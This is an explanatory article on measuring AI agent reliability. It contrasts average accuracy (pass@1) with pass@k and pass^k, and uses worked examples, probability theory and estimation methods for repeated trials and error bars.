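# Average accuracy versus consistent success in measuring AI reliability

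## What an accuracy score counts and what it leaves out

The usual way to measure an AI system is to run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers or automatic checks, and report its accuracy, the share of problems it gets right. Two systems with the same accuracy of 80% can differ in how dependable they are. One might solve the same four-fifths of the problems every time and always fail the rest, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing any problem on each attempt, including problems it has just solved. People can learn which jobs not to give the first system, but they can't do this with the second, because it might fail at any job. The difference matters most for agents, which are language models set up to use tools and act on files, databases and customer accounts.

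Systems of the second sort exist because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes chance, but online model services still give varying answers, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In a passage Simon Willison quotes, the post attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change the number of requests a machine processes in one batch. Batch size can affect how the arithmetic is rounded, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources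 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of reasoning. Some users cannot choose temperature 0, because Claude 5 Sonnet now ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An agent's computing environment can also affect its results. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave coding agents more computer memory, their scores on the same problems rose. If a second language model plays the customer in a test conversation (a simulated user), its words also vary from one conversation to the next.

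Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, followed one such split token by token. Two runs of the same model, at temperature 0, tried to make the same change to Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run went on to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source, and this small difference in phrasing led to different first commands. One run looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The researchers also ran twelve combinations of model, temperature and harness (the software around a model that lets it use tools, read files and act) ten times each on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. They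 point out that most papers run each task only once. A single run can give a fair idea of the average, but it cannot distinguish the two 80% systems, because it records one pass or fail per problem and doesn't show whether a second attempt would have had the same result.

### Three scores from one table

Seeing the difference between average accuracy and consistent success requires repeating the tasks. A task (or item) is one problem in a test, such as a question to answer or a customer request to carry out. A trial is one complete, fresh attempt at a task. For example, a shop might test a customer-service agent on three tasks, with four trials of each.

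| Task | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 |
| Exchange a pair of shoes | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 of 4 |
| Split a refund between two cards | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 of 4 |

Average accuracy, which researchers call pass@1, is the share of single trials that succeed, averaged over all tasks. Here the shares for the three tasks are 100%, 75% and 25%, so pass@1 is 67%.

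The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of the same task succeeds, averaged over tasks. With k = 4 the agent scores 100%, since every row contains a success. The metric pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k trials of the same task succeed, also averaged over tasks. Only the address change succeeded in all four trials, so pass^4 is 33%. For k = 2, each row has six possible pairs of trials. Three of the six pairs in the refund row include its one success, and every pair in the other two rows includes at least one, so pass@2 is the average of 1, 1 and ½, or 83%. Both trials succeed in all six pairs for the address, in three of six for the shoes and in none for the refund, so pass^2 is 50%. The two metrics are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

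Another agent passes all four trials of the address change, all four of the exchange and none of the refund. It also has eight passes in twelve trials, for a pass@1 of 67%. But its pass@4 and pass^4 are also 67%, because its result on each task never varies. This agent has perfect consistency, which means getting the same result on every trial of a task, whether right or wrong. It has consistent success, which means getting the right result on every trial, on two of the three tasks. Consistency and consistent success need separate names because an agent that fails every trial is also perfectly consistent.

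Each row of such a table reflects a task-level success probability p, which is the long-run share of trials in which a given system succeeds on one particular task. Nobody observes p directly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, gives pass^k for a single task as p^k if trials are independent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) presents its formulas with the caution that four passes in four trials do not establish that p is 1. Estimating these scores from few trials is a separate problem.

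The three scores can differ widely for real agents. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five trials, and 15.5% of them all five times. The same runs therefore support saying both that the agent can solve more than half the tasks and that it reliably solves fewer than a sixth.

These calculations all depend on how a pass is defined, and the right definition is not always obvious. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, each trial gets a graded score and passes if it reaches 0.75. Small changes to this threshold hardly affect the ranking of models by pass^3, but at 0.90 the ranking's correlation with the original drops to 0.74 (on Kendall's measure, where 1 means an identical order). An automatic check can also fail a good result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes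 a Claude model that found a loophole in an airline's policy and served the customer better than the test's designers had foreseen, which the test counted as a failure. Repeating trials does not correct a faulty check, and a check that wrongly rejects a sound solution every time gives the same scores as an agent that consistently fails.

### Picking the good attempt out of many

Pass@k, the older of the two repeated-trial metrics, comes from research on generating programs automatically. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for turning line-by-line descriptions of a program into working C++ code. The system could try candidate programs on public test cases before submitting a final one, which also had to pass hidden test cases. The paper reports the "success rate at B", the fraction of problems for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. The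 first candidate alone succeeded on about 25% of the problems, and a budget of 100 trials raised this to 44.7%. Those trials were steps in a search through a ranked list of candidates, not fresh attempts in the sense used here, but the metric already reflects the idea behind pass@k, that wrong attempts do little harm when a test can reject them.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the pass@k metric its present form, crediting Kulal's group, and introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. They wrote 164 programming problems with unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a piece of code does. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each (pass@1) and solved 70.2% at least once with 100 samples each (pass@100). The paper prints three of the problems with the model's probability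 of solving each in a single sample: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even a probability of 0.005 gives a 39% chance of at least one correct program in 100 independent samples, which is why pass@100 can be so much higher than pass@1.

A user may never receive that correct program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle" that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples, and they also measured success rates without one. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose among 100. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. Choosing by the model's own probabilities therefore gained about seven points over a single sample, compared with roughly 40 for choosing by the unit tests. Chen and colleagues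 give autocomplete as an example of work without an oracle, where a programmer sees one suggestion while typing and has no tests to run on it.

Customer service is like autocomplete in this respect, and the stakes are often higher. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers. They argued that pass@k suits discovering solutions where good verification exists, while real-world work such as customer service calls for reliability and consistency. The customer's hidden instructions and the starting database stay fixed between trials, so only the wording of the conversation varies, because the agent and the simulated customer are both models that generate it by sampling.

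### Which score fits which work

According to Anthropic, the choice of score depends on the product, with pass@k for cases where one good result is enough and pass^k for cases where users need the agent to work every time. In most cases, the choice comes down to whether an attempt is checked before it has consequences. Pass@k fits work with an easy and reliable check, such as code with thorough tests or a proof that a computer can verify, because a failed attempt wastes only some computing time. Pass^k fits work in which an error reaches someone before anybody catches it. In the shop that Yao and colleagues simulate, for example, an agent may modify or cancel a pending order only once, so it cannot correct a wrong modification with a second attempt.

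The check has to be available where the system is used, not only in the laboratory. For example, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, report pass@8 on competition mathematics problems, which is easy to compute because the final answers are known. Someone with a new problem has no answer key, so eight different answers may be little more help than one. In research of this kind, pass@k measures what a model can achieve at all. But according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what the model will achieve after further training.

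In customer service, pass^k is useful to whoever must decide which requests the agent can handle without supervision. Customers have no reason to ask for eight successes in a row. Each gets one attempt, so the chance that a given customer leaves satisfied is an average over single trials, provided that the test has the same mix of requests as the shop. Both agents in the shop example fail a third of the time on average, but the manager of the second can avoid the failures by sending every refund to a human colleague, at least as far as twelve trials can show. With the first agent, the same measure would still leave the shoe exchange failing now and then. A high pass^k relative to pass@1 indicates that failures are concentrated in particular tasks, where somebody can find them, so the two numbers are more useful together than either is alone. Reporting pass@k beside them requires no extra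 runs. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper about checks on an agent's actions, computes pass@3 and pass^3 from the same three runs per task.

### Repeats, queues and rewordings

Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, but explanations often describe it as the chance of serving k customers in a row. In *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, Schmid (2025) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate, and describes its pass^3 of 34.3% as the chance of handling three consecutive requests. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, reports a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent with eight successes in ten trials, and describes this as the chance that eight users in a row are served well. The 2.2% is an estimate from ten trials; an agent with a true success probability of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17%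 of the time. Both descriptions are correct if every customer brings the same task, or tasks on which the agent has the same success probability.

They fail when the tasks differ. Suppose three customers come to the shop, each with a different one of the three tasks. If the shares in the table were the true probabilities, the first agent would serve all three with probability 1 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 19%. The rival agent would never serve all three, because it always fails at the refund. But pass^3, calculated from the same trials, is 42% for the first agent and 67% for the rival. The two measures rank the agents in opposite orders, and both are correct. An agent's chance of completing every task in a mixed queue can be no higher than its chance of completing the one it does worst, while pass^k gives full credit for each task the agent has mastered and little for the others.

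A third demand is that a system succeed at the same task when the request is worded differently. *WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026), a paper on training data for service agents, lists some of the ways customers vary a single request, such as revealing the details gradually, correcting a mistake halfway through or adding irrelevant small talk. The goal and the correct action stay the same. Repeated trials with a simulated user include a little of this variation by accident, but nobody controls how much. The stricter method is to write the versions in advance as a prompt family, a set of prompts that pose the same task with controlled changes. The result is reported as worst-case accuracy, the share of tasks answered correctly under every tested version. Repeated trials cannot replace this method. A program that always returned the same answer to the same string of characters would have a pass^k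 equal to its pass@1 for any k, but it might still fail when a customer gave the booking reference before the date instead of after it.

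## The probability theory of succeeding every time

### Averaging the powers

An agent's success probability p on a single task is enough to work out how it will do on repeated trials of that task. Suppose the shop's agent exchanges a pair of shoes successfully with probability 0.75, and one trial has no influence on the next. The chance of two successes in a row is 0.75 × 0.75, and the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark has many tasks, each with its own p, and both metrics average over them, which gives two formulas:

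pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Raising each task's p to the power k and then averaging gives a different number from averaging first and then raising the result to the power k. The following calculation extends a small example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. An agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three-quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the remaining quarter, so its average accuracy is 0.35. The cube of 0.35 is 4.3%, but the agent's actual pass^3 is 13.4%, the weighted average of the separate cubes, 0.008 and 0.512. Pass^k can change with either the mix of tasks, which determines the weights, or the agent, which determines the probabilities.

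The formulas assume that trials of the same task are independent, as they should be if each one starts afresh. Even under this assumption, an observer who sees an agent pass a task once should expect it to pass that task again more often than its average accuracy suggests, because the pass is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones for that agent.

### Why uneven difficulty raises pass^k

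If an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 on each of two tasks, and a change to the agent raises one probability to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.7, the average stays at 0.8. The chance of eight successes in a row, which was 0.168 on both tasks, rises to 0.430 on the easier task and falls to 0.058 on the harder one, for an average of 0.244. The gain is larger than the loss because the curve of p^k, the chance of k successes in a row, gets steeper as p approaches 1.

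Mathematicians call a curve of this shape convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

pass^k ≥ (average accuracy)^k

and for k of 2 or more the two sides are equal only if p is the same on every task. The curve of (1 − p)^k is convex too, but pass@k subtracts it from 1, which turns the inequality round: pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − average accuracy)^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper that applies older software-reliability mathematics to agents, proves both results. For k = 2 the size of the difference has a simple form, since pass^2 is the square of the average accuracy plus the variance of p across tasks.

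Average accuracy is the limit on the other side. Pass^k cannot exceed it, since p^k is never larger than p, and pass@k cannot fall below it. Each equals average accuracy only when every p is either 0 or 1. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a hypothetical financial company that has measured an average accuracy of 72% for its refund agent and also tracks pass^5. From the 72% alone, the company could conclude only that pass^5 is between 19% and 72%.

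Real results sometimes look like the all-or-nothing case. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in several stages. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equals its pass@3, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. Three attempts are too few to show that the probabilities of success are exactly 0 and 1. The two measures are also equal, at zero, when an agent fails every attempt, as one agent did on all 18 tasks in another group.

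### Four agents with the same average

Four imaginary agents, each with an average accuracy of 0.8, can illustrate how much of the range between the two limits matters in practice. The first has p = 0.8 on every task. The second succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and fails every time on the rest. The other two lie between these extremes, and describing them requires a distribution of p across tasks.

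The usual choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and the larger the sum α + β, the more closely the values cluster around that average. Under Beta(8, 2), about 98% of tasks have a p above 0.5, but fewer than a quarter have one above 0.9. Beta(0.8, 0.2) has the same average and a very different shape, with about 59% of tasks above 0.9 and 17% below 0.5. For any beta distribution,

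pass^k = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

with k factors in all. Each factor is the chance that the next trial of a task succeeds after an unbroken run of successes on it. For Beta(8, 2) the factors begin 0.80, 0.82, 0.83 and reach 0.88 at the eighth trial. For Beta(0.8, 0.2) they begin 0.80, 0.90, 0.93 and reach 0.975. The agent does not improve between trials. The tasks that it has passed every time so far are increasingly the ones that it rarely fails.

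| How p varies across tasks | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass^16 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every task | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.028 | over 0.999 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.655 | 0.265 | 0.120 | over 0.999 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.720 | 0.561 | 0.491 | 0.959 |
| 1 on four tasks in five, 0 on the fifth | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

So the same average accuracy is compatible with a pass^8 of 17% and with one of 80%. The rate of decline also differs. With p = 0.8 on every task, doubling k squares the score, which falls to about 3% at k = 16. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2), going from 8 trials to 16 lowers the score by only about an eighth, because the agent has already failed at least once on most of the tasks it was going to fail.

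The beta distribution is convenient, but real tasks need not follow it. No beta distribution assigns a positive share of tasks to exactly p = 1, so its pass^k always falls towards zero as k grows. If an agent never fails on some share of tasks, its pass^k never drops below that share, and a beta distribution will underestimate it for large k. Which distribution fits real agents has to be measured.

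### Rankings that change with k

If an agent's probability p of succeeding at a task is even slightly below 1, p^k shrinks towards zero as k grows. So for large k, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, while pass@k approaches the share on which it has any chance of success. The two measures can rank agents differently, and either ranking can differ from the one given by average accuracy.

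Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while agent B solves the same three-quarters of tasks every time and never solves the rest. Agent A has the higher average accuracy, 90% to 75%. It also leads by 81% to 75% on pass^2, where pass^k is the chance of solving a task on all k attempts. But agent B leads by 75% to 73% on pass^3 and by 75% to 43% on pass^8. On pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts, agent A's lead grows with k, reaching 99.9% to 75% at k = 3.

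Agents with equal averages can also swap ranks as k grows, sometimes only at a fairly high k. Suppose one agent has p = 0.95 on 80% of the tasks and 0.2 on the rest, and a second has p = 1 on 60% of the tasks and 0.5 on the rest. Both average 0.8. The first leads on pass^2 by 73% to 70% and is still just ahead at k = 5. The second leads from k = 6, and by k = 8 it is ahead by 60% to 53%. A comparison published at k = 3 or 4 would rank them in the opposite order from one at k = 8. Anyone who ranks agents by pass^k should have a reason for the chosen k or report results for several values.

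Training can raise pass^k while barely changing pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares a language model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after a further round of training by trial and reward. Average accuracy rose in all five business settings, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. The two versions had nearly the same pass@20, while pass^k improved more noticeably. The formulas suggest why this can happen. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 on a task adds almost nothing to the chance of at least one success in 20 trials, which was already nearly certain, but it multiplies the chance of five successes in a row by about ten. The paper likewise interprets its results as showing that training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

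### A run of different tasks

A shop's working day is not one request repeated eight times. As with the three customers who each brought a different task, an agent's chance of completing a fixed list of m tasks at one attempt each is the product of the separate probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ, if the attempts are independent. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, numbers with a given average have their largest product when they are all equal. Hence

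chance of completing the list ≤ (average p)^m

This limit has the same form as Jensen's, but with the inequality reversed. Three lists of five tasks, each with an average p of 0.8, show how much the two quantities can differ.

| p on the five tasks | pass^5 | All five succeed, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.284 |
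| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.800 | 0 |

As the difficulty becomes more uneven, pass^5 rises and the chance of completing the list falls.

Customers, however, do not arrive with a fixed list. If each one brings a random request from the same mix, independently of the others, each has a chance of success equal to the average p. The chance that m customers are all satisfied is then exactly (average p)^m, however p varies across the requests. The agent that can never do one task in five satisfies five random customers with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, which is the chance that none of them brings the impossible request. The agent with p = 0.8 on every task has the same 33% chance.

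Uneven difficulty therefore raises pass^k, has no effect on the chance of completing a random mixed workload, and lowers the chance of completing a fixed list. A company that wants to know how often its agent will get through a morning without a mistake should start from average accuracy on its own mix of requests, because pass^k would make an uneven agent look too good. But the result for random customers holds only when both of its conditions are met. If an airline changes its baggage rules, half of the morning's callers may ask about baggage, and their requests are then no longer independent.

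### Two kinds of correlated failure

Engineers call failures correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. An AI agent's failures can be correlated in two ways. The agent can fail repeatedly at the same task because that task is hard for it, or it can fail at many tasks for one shared reason, such as a misread policy or a broken tool. The two can overlap, but they require different responses.

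The spread of p describes recurring failures, which limit what a second attempt can achieve. The four agents with an average accuracy of 0.8 all fail one trial in five. Somebody might notice a failure and let the agent try the same task again. Or, if the task is a yes-or-no decision, the company might run the agent three times and take the majority answer.

| How p varies across tasks | Retry succeeds after one failure | Majority of three is wrong |
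|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every task | 80% | 10.4% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 73% | 12.7% |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 40% | 18.4% |
| 1 on four tasks in five, 0 on the fifth | 0% | 20.0% |

If every task has the same success probability p, a retry fixes most failures and voting almost halves the error rate. Neither helps if the same tasks fail every time, and three matching answers may then be the same mistake repeated. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2), each failure on a task lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and after three failures that chance is 20%.

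Sending work to people, by contrast, helps most when the same tasks always fail, as with the shop's refunds, and not at all when p is 0.8 on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the favourable case as an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. The set has to be identifiable because staff must recognise the hard requests when they come in. A task that failed in every test helps them do this only if they can see what new requests have in common with it.

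Other failures share a cause. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but its agent counts from the date of purchase. The agent will wrongly refuse a whole class of customers, even if they ask again. A second copy of the model, reading the same policy, may well approve the refusals. In a benchmark, this misreading might cause ten failed tasks, and rewriting one sentence of the policy might fix all ten. Until then, the practical course is to have people handle every request that depends on the return deadline, including requests that nobody has tested.

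Some shared causes of failure are temporary. Suppose that in nine weeks out of ten the shop's agent serves each customer successfully with probability 0.85, but in the tenth week a faulty database connection lowers this to 0.35. The long-run average is again 0.8. The chance of serving eight customers in a row successfully is 24.5%, compared with 16.8% for an agent with a steady 0.8, so the unstable agent looks better on this measure. But in the bad week about 65 of every 100 customers leave unsatisfied, whereas the steady agent would almost never fail half of a hundred, and neither the average nor a count of perfect runs shows this difference. Retries in such a week help little until the connection is repaired, after which they work well. The best check monitors the failure rate over time and stops the agent when it jumps.

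*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a single formula for both kinds of correlation. In the formula, trials share some hidden condition, such as a prompt template, the state of a cache or task difficulty. The paper proposes comparing the observed pass^k with average accuracy raised to the power k, and investigating if the gap is large. The calculation is sound, but on an ordinary benchmark it can't separate the causes, because tasks of unequal difficulty produce a gap even if every trial runs under identical conditions. To detect a shared cause that comes and goes, an evaluator would have to hold the task fixed and compare, for example, trials from the same hour with trials from different days.

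Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a 1985 NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee, gives the theory for when they don't. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their key idea was that the demands on a program vary in difficulty. Jensen's inequality applies again, this time to failures. Suppose each version fails on 1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 10,000. But if all the failures fall on a difficult 2% of inputs, where each version fails half the time, both fail together on one input in 200.

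*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers with the same training, programming language or reference materials tend to misinterpret a specification in the same way. It describes an experiment in which separately written versions of a program failed together significantly more often than independence predicted, and a few categories of fault accounted for most of the joint failures. Language models that learned from much the same text may also fail together. With models, engineers can vary the model, the programming language and the prompt instead of the programming team. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets up a study that varies all three, with twelve models and 224 problems, to measure how often solutions fail together.

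*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can improve reliability usefully even when their failures aren't independent. But without independence, the error rates can't simply be multiplied. If an agent errs on 5% of requests and a checking model misses 5% of errors in general, more than one request in 400 may still go wrong, because the checker may miss far more than 5% of the errors this agent makes.

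### The 97% and 34% figures

A common illustration of the gap between the two metrics is an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. The formulas give these values when p = 0.7 on every task (1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% and 0.7³ = 34.3%). Some writers present the figures as the result of this calculation. But *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026), which proposes a standard way of connecting agents to tests, attributes them to "empirical testing" and concludes from the 63-point gap that current methods routinely overestimate how reliable agents are.

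The paper describes a protocol and leaves its own experiments to future work. For these numbers, it cites *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), an article by the agency Digital Applied. The article starts from an agent with a 70% success rate per trial and explains that it cubes that rate to get its pass^3 values. For its account of the two metrics, it cites Schmid's explainer from March 2025, in which both the flight-rebooking agent and its 70% success rate are imaginary. Nobody in this chain ran an agent on a task and counted the results, yet the paper presents the calculation as an empirical finding.

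An agent with an average accuracy of 70% can have a pass^3 anywhere from 34.3% to 70% and a pass@3 anywhere from 70% to 97.3%. The 63-point gap between 34.3% and 97.3% is the largest possible, and it requires the agent to have the same probability of success, p, on every task. Digital Applied writes that these two figures hold for every agent with 70% accuracy, but they don't if p varies between tasks. If p follows Beta(0.7, 0.3), for example, pass^3 is 54% and pass@3 is 85%, which halves the gap.

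TinyFish, a company whose newsletter repeats the example, puts the chance of handling three consecutive requests at 34%. That figure is correct if the requests are random and independent, however much p varies.

Real agents fall well inside the limits. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of one model on 500 coding tasks, with scores of 70.6% and 72.8%. The model passed 66.4% of the tasks both times, compared with the 51% expected if every task had been equally hard for it. The difference was proportionally larger for the coding agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. If every task had been equally hard for that agent, it would have solved 88% at least once in five trials and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, so an estimate from the average alone would have understated its consistent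 success about thirtyfold.

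## Estimating repeated success from a limited number of runs

Agents are slow and expensive to run, so most tasks get only a few trials, which provide weak evidence about p, the underlying probability that the agent succeeds at the task.

### Counting sets of trials

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task. The standard estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only successes:

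estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. For pass@k, the estimate is 1 minus the share of sets that contain only failures:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The shop example applied this method to the pairs of trials in each row. *AgentWorld* reports a pass^8 of 2.2% for eight successes in ten trials, which matches the same formula because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials avoids both failures. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

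Both estimates are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the whole evaluation they would average out at the true values. The more obvious "plug-in" estimate of pass^k, which raises the observed success rate c/n to the power k, is too high on average. With 19 successes in 20 trials and k = 20, it gives 0.95^20, or about 0.36, while the unbiased estimate is 0 because the only possible set of 20 trials includes the failure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains that the plug-in method amounts to drawing trials with replacement, so the same successful run can be counted more than once. Since the curve of p^k is convex, chance variation in the observed rate raises the average plug-in estimate above the true pass^k.

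The bias of the plug-in estimate can be large. If p is 0.9, the true pass^20 is 12%, but plug-in estimates from 20 trials average 26%. On a single task the unbiased estimate is hardly more accurate, since with n = k it can only be 0 or 1, but it is much more accurate when averaged over many tasks. With 100 such tasks, the unbiased estimate would typically miss by about 3 percentage points, while the plug-in estimate would be about 14 points too high, and adding tasks would not reduce the plug-in estimate's bias. Readers of a published pass^20 therefore need to know which formula produced it.

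The unbiased formula also works only when k is no larger than n, the number of trials per task. An evaluator who runs five trials per task and reports pass^20 must have used the plug-in method or fitted a distribution such as the beta, and the result depends on that choice.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that passes all 20 trials of a task gets an estimated pass^20 of 100%. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, then gives zero, although the agent's true success rate p may still be below 1. A better approach is to find how low p could be before 20 straight successes became implausible. At p = 0.86 they would happen about 5% of the time, so 0.86 is the 95% lower confidence bound. An agent at that bound would have about a 5% chance of succeeding another 20 times in a row.

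| Trials of one task, all successful | 95% lower bound for p | pass^20 if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 5% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 299 | 0.99 | 82% |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 98% |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a lower bound of 0.99 on the success rate from 299 to 473. Few evaluators can run that many trials on every task in a benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 coding runs, and 299 trials of each of their 500 tasks would require 149,500 runs for one agent.

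The bounds in the table apply to a task that the evaluator chose before seeing the results. An agent with p = 0.9 on each of 100 tasks would pass all 20 trials on about 12 of them by luck. If a manager then judged those 12 tasks safe to leave unsupervised, the agent would still fail one time in ten on them. Running new trials on the selected tasks would reveal the mistake.

### Which tasks, and which trials

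A benchmark with many tasks can still give a good estimate of the average, because good luck on one task tends to cancel bad luck on another. Its precision depends on which tasks ended up in the benchmark and on how the individual trials turned out. If M tasks are a random sample from a larger population, and each gets n trials, the variance of the measured average accuracy is

(variance of p across tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × n)

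Running each task more times reduces only the variance caused by randomness between runs, not the variance caused by the choice of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

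Evaluators who count every trial as a separate piece of evidence overlook variation between tasks and can underestimate the uncertainty in the average success rate. In a simulation from the hierarchical framework, 20 tasks with 20 trials each had an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gives 7.3 points, almost three times as much.

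Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, correct for such groups. The method counts a group as one observation if its results always agree, and gives the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated. Miller applied it to related questions, such as several about one passage. On a reading test called DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, cites Miller for a more than threefold difference but attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. Miller's figure came from questions that shared a passage, although the framework's simulation suggests that repeated trials can have a similarly large effect.

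The bootstrap is another way to get an error bar. A program draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the benchmark. It then recalculates the score, and repeats the process thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Each drawn task must keep all its original trials. If the program also redraws the trials within a task, it may pick the same successful run several times, which reintroduces the plug-in bias. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. The same reasoning applies to pass^k on a large benchmark, since evaluators can calculate one unbiased estimate per task and take the standard error of their mean.

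An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more trials per task. With 2,000 trials, they could run 2,000 tasks once or 100 tasks 20 times. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of average accuracy is 1.1 percentage points in the first case and 3.0 in the second. When new tasks are available, adding them therefore improves the estimate of average accuracy more than repeating existing ones. But one trial per task gives no information about pass^20, so an evaluator who wants both numbers has to accept a less precise average.

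The choice also depends on which population the score should describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, so its uncertainty comes only from random variation between trials. Generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions, so its uncertainty also includes the choice of questions. In the framework's simulation, the standard error is 2.0 points for the 20 tasks themselves and 7.3 for the population behind them. The pooled calculation gives 2.5 points, which is wrong for both. A shop whose future customers will bring requests outside the test needs the larger figure. That figure assumes the tested requests are a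 representative sample, and running more trials cannot correct the problem if they are not.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which use all the results together to estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. They tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averages, with narrower error bars. But it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

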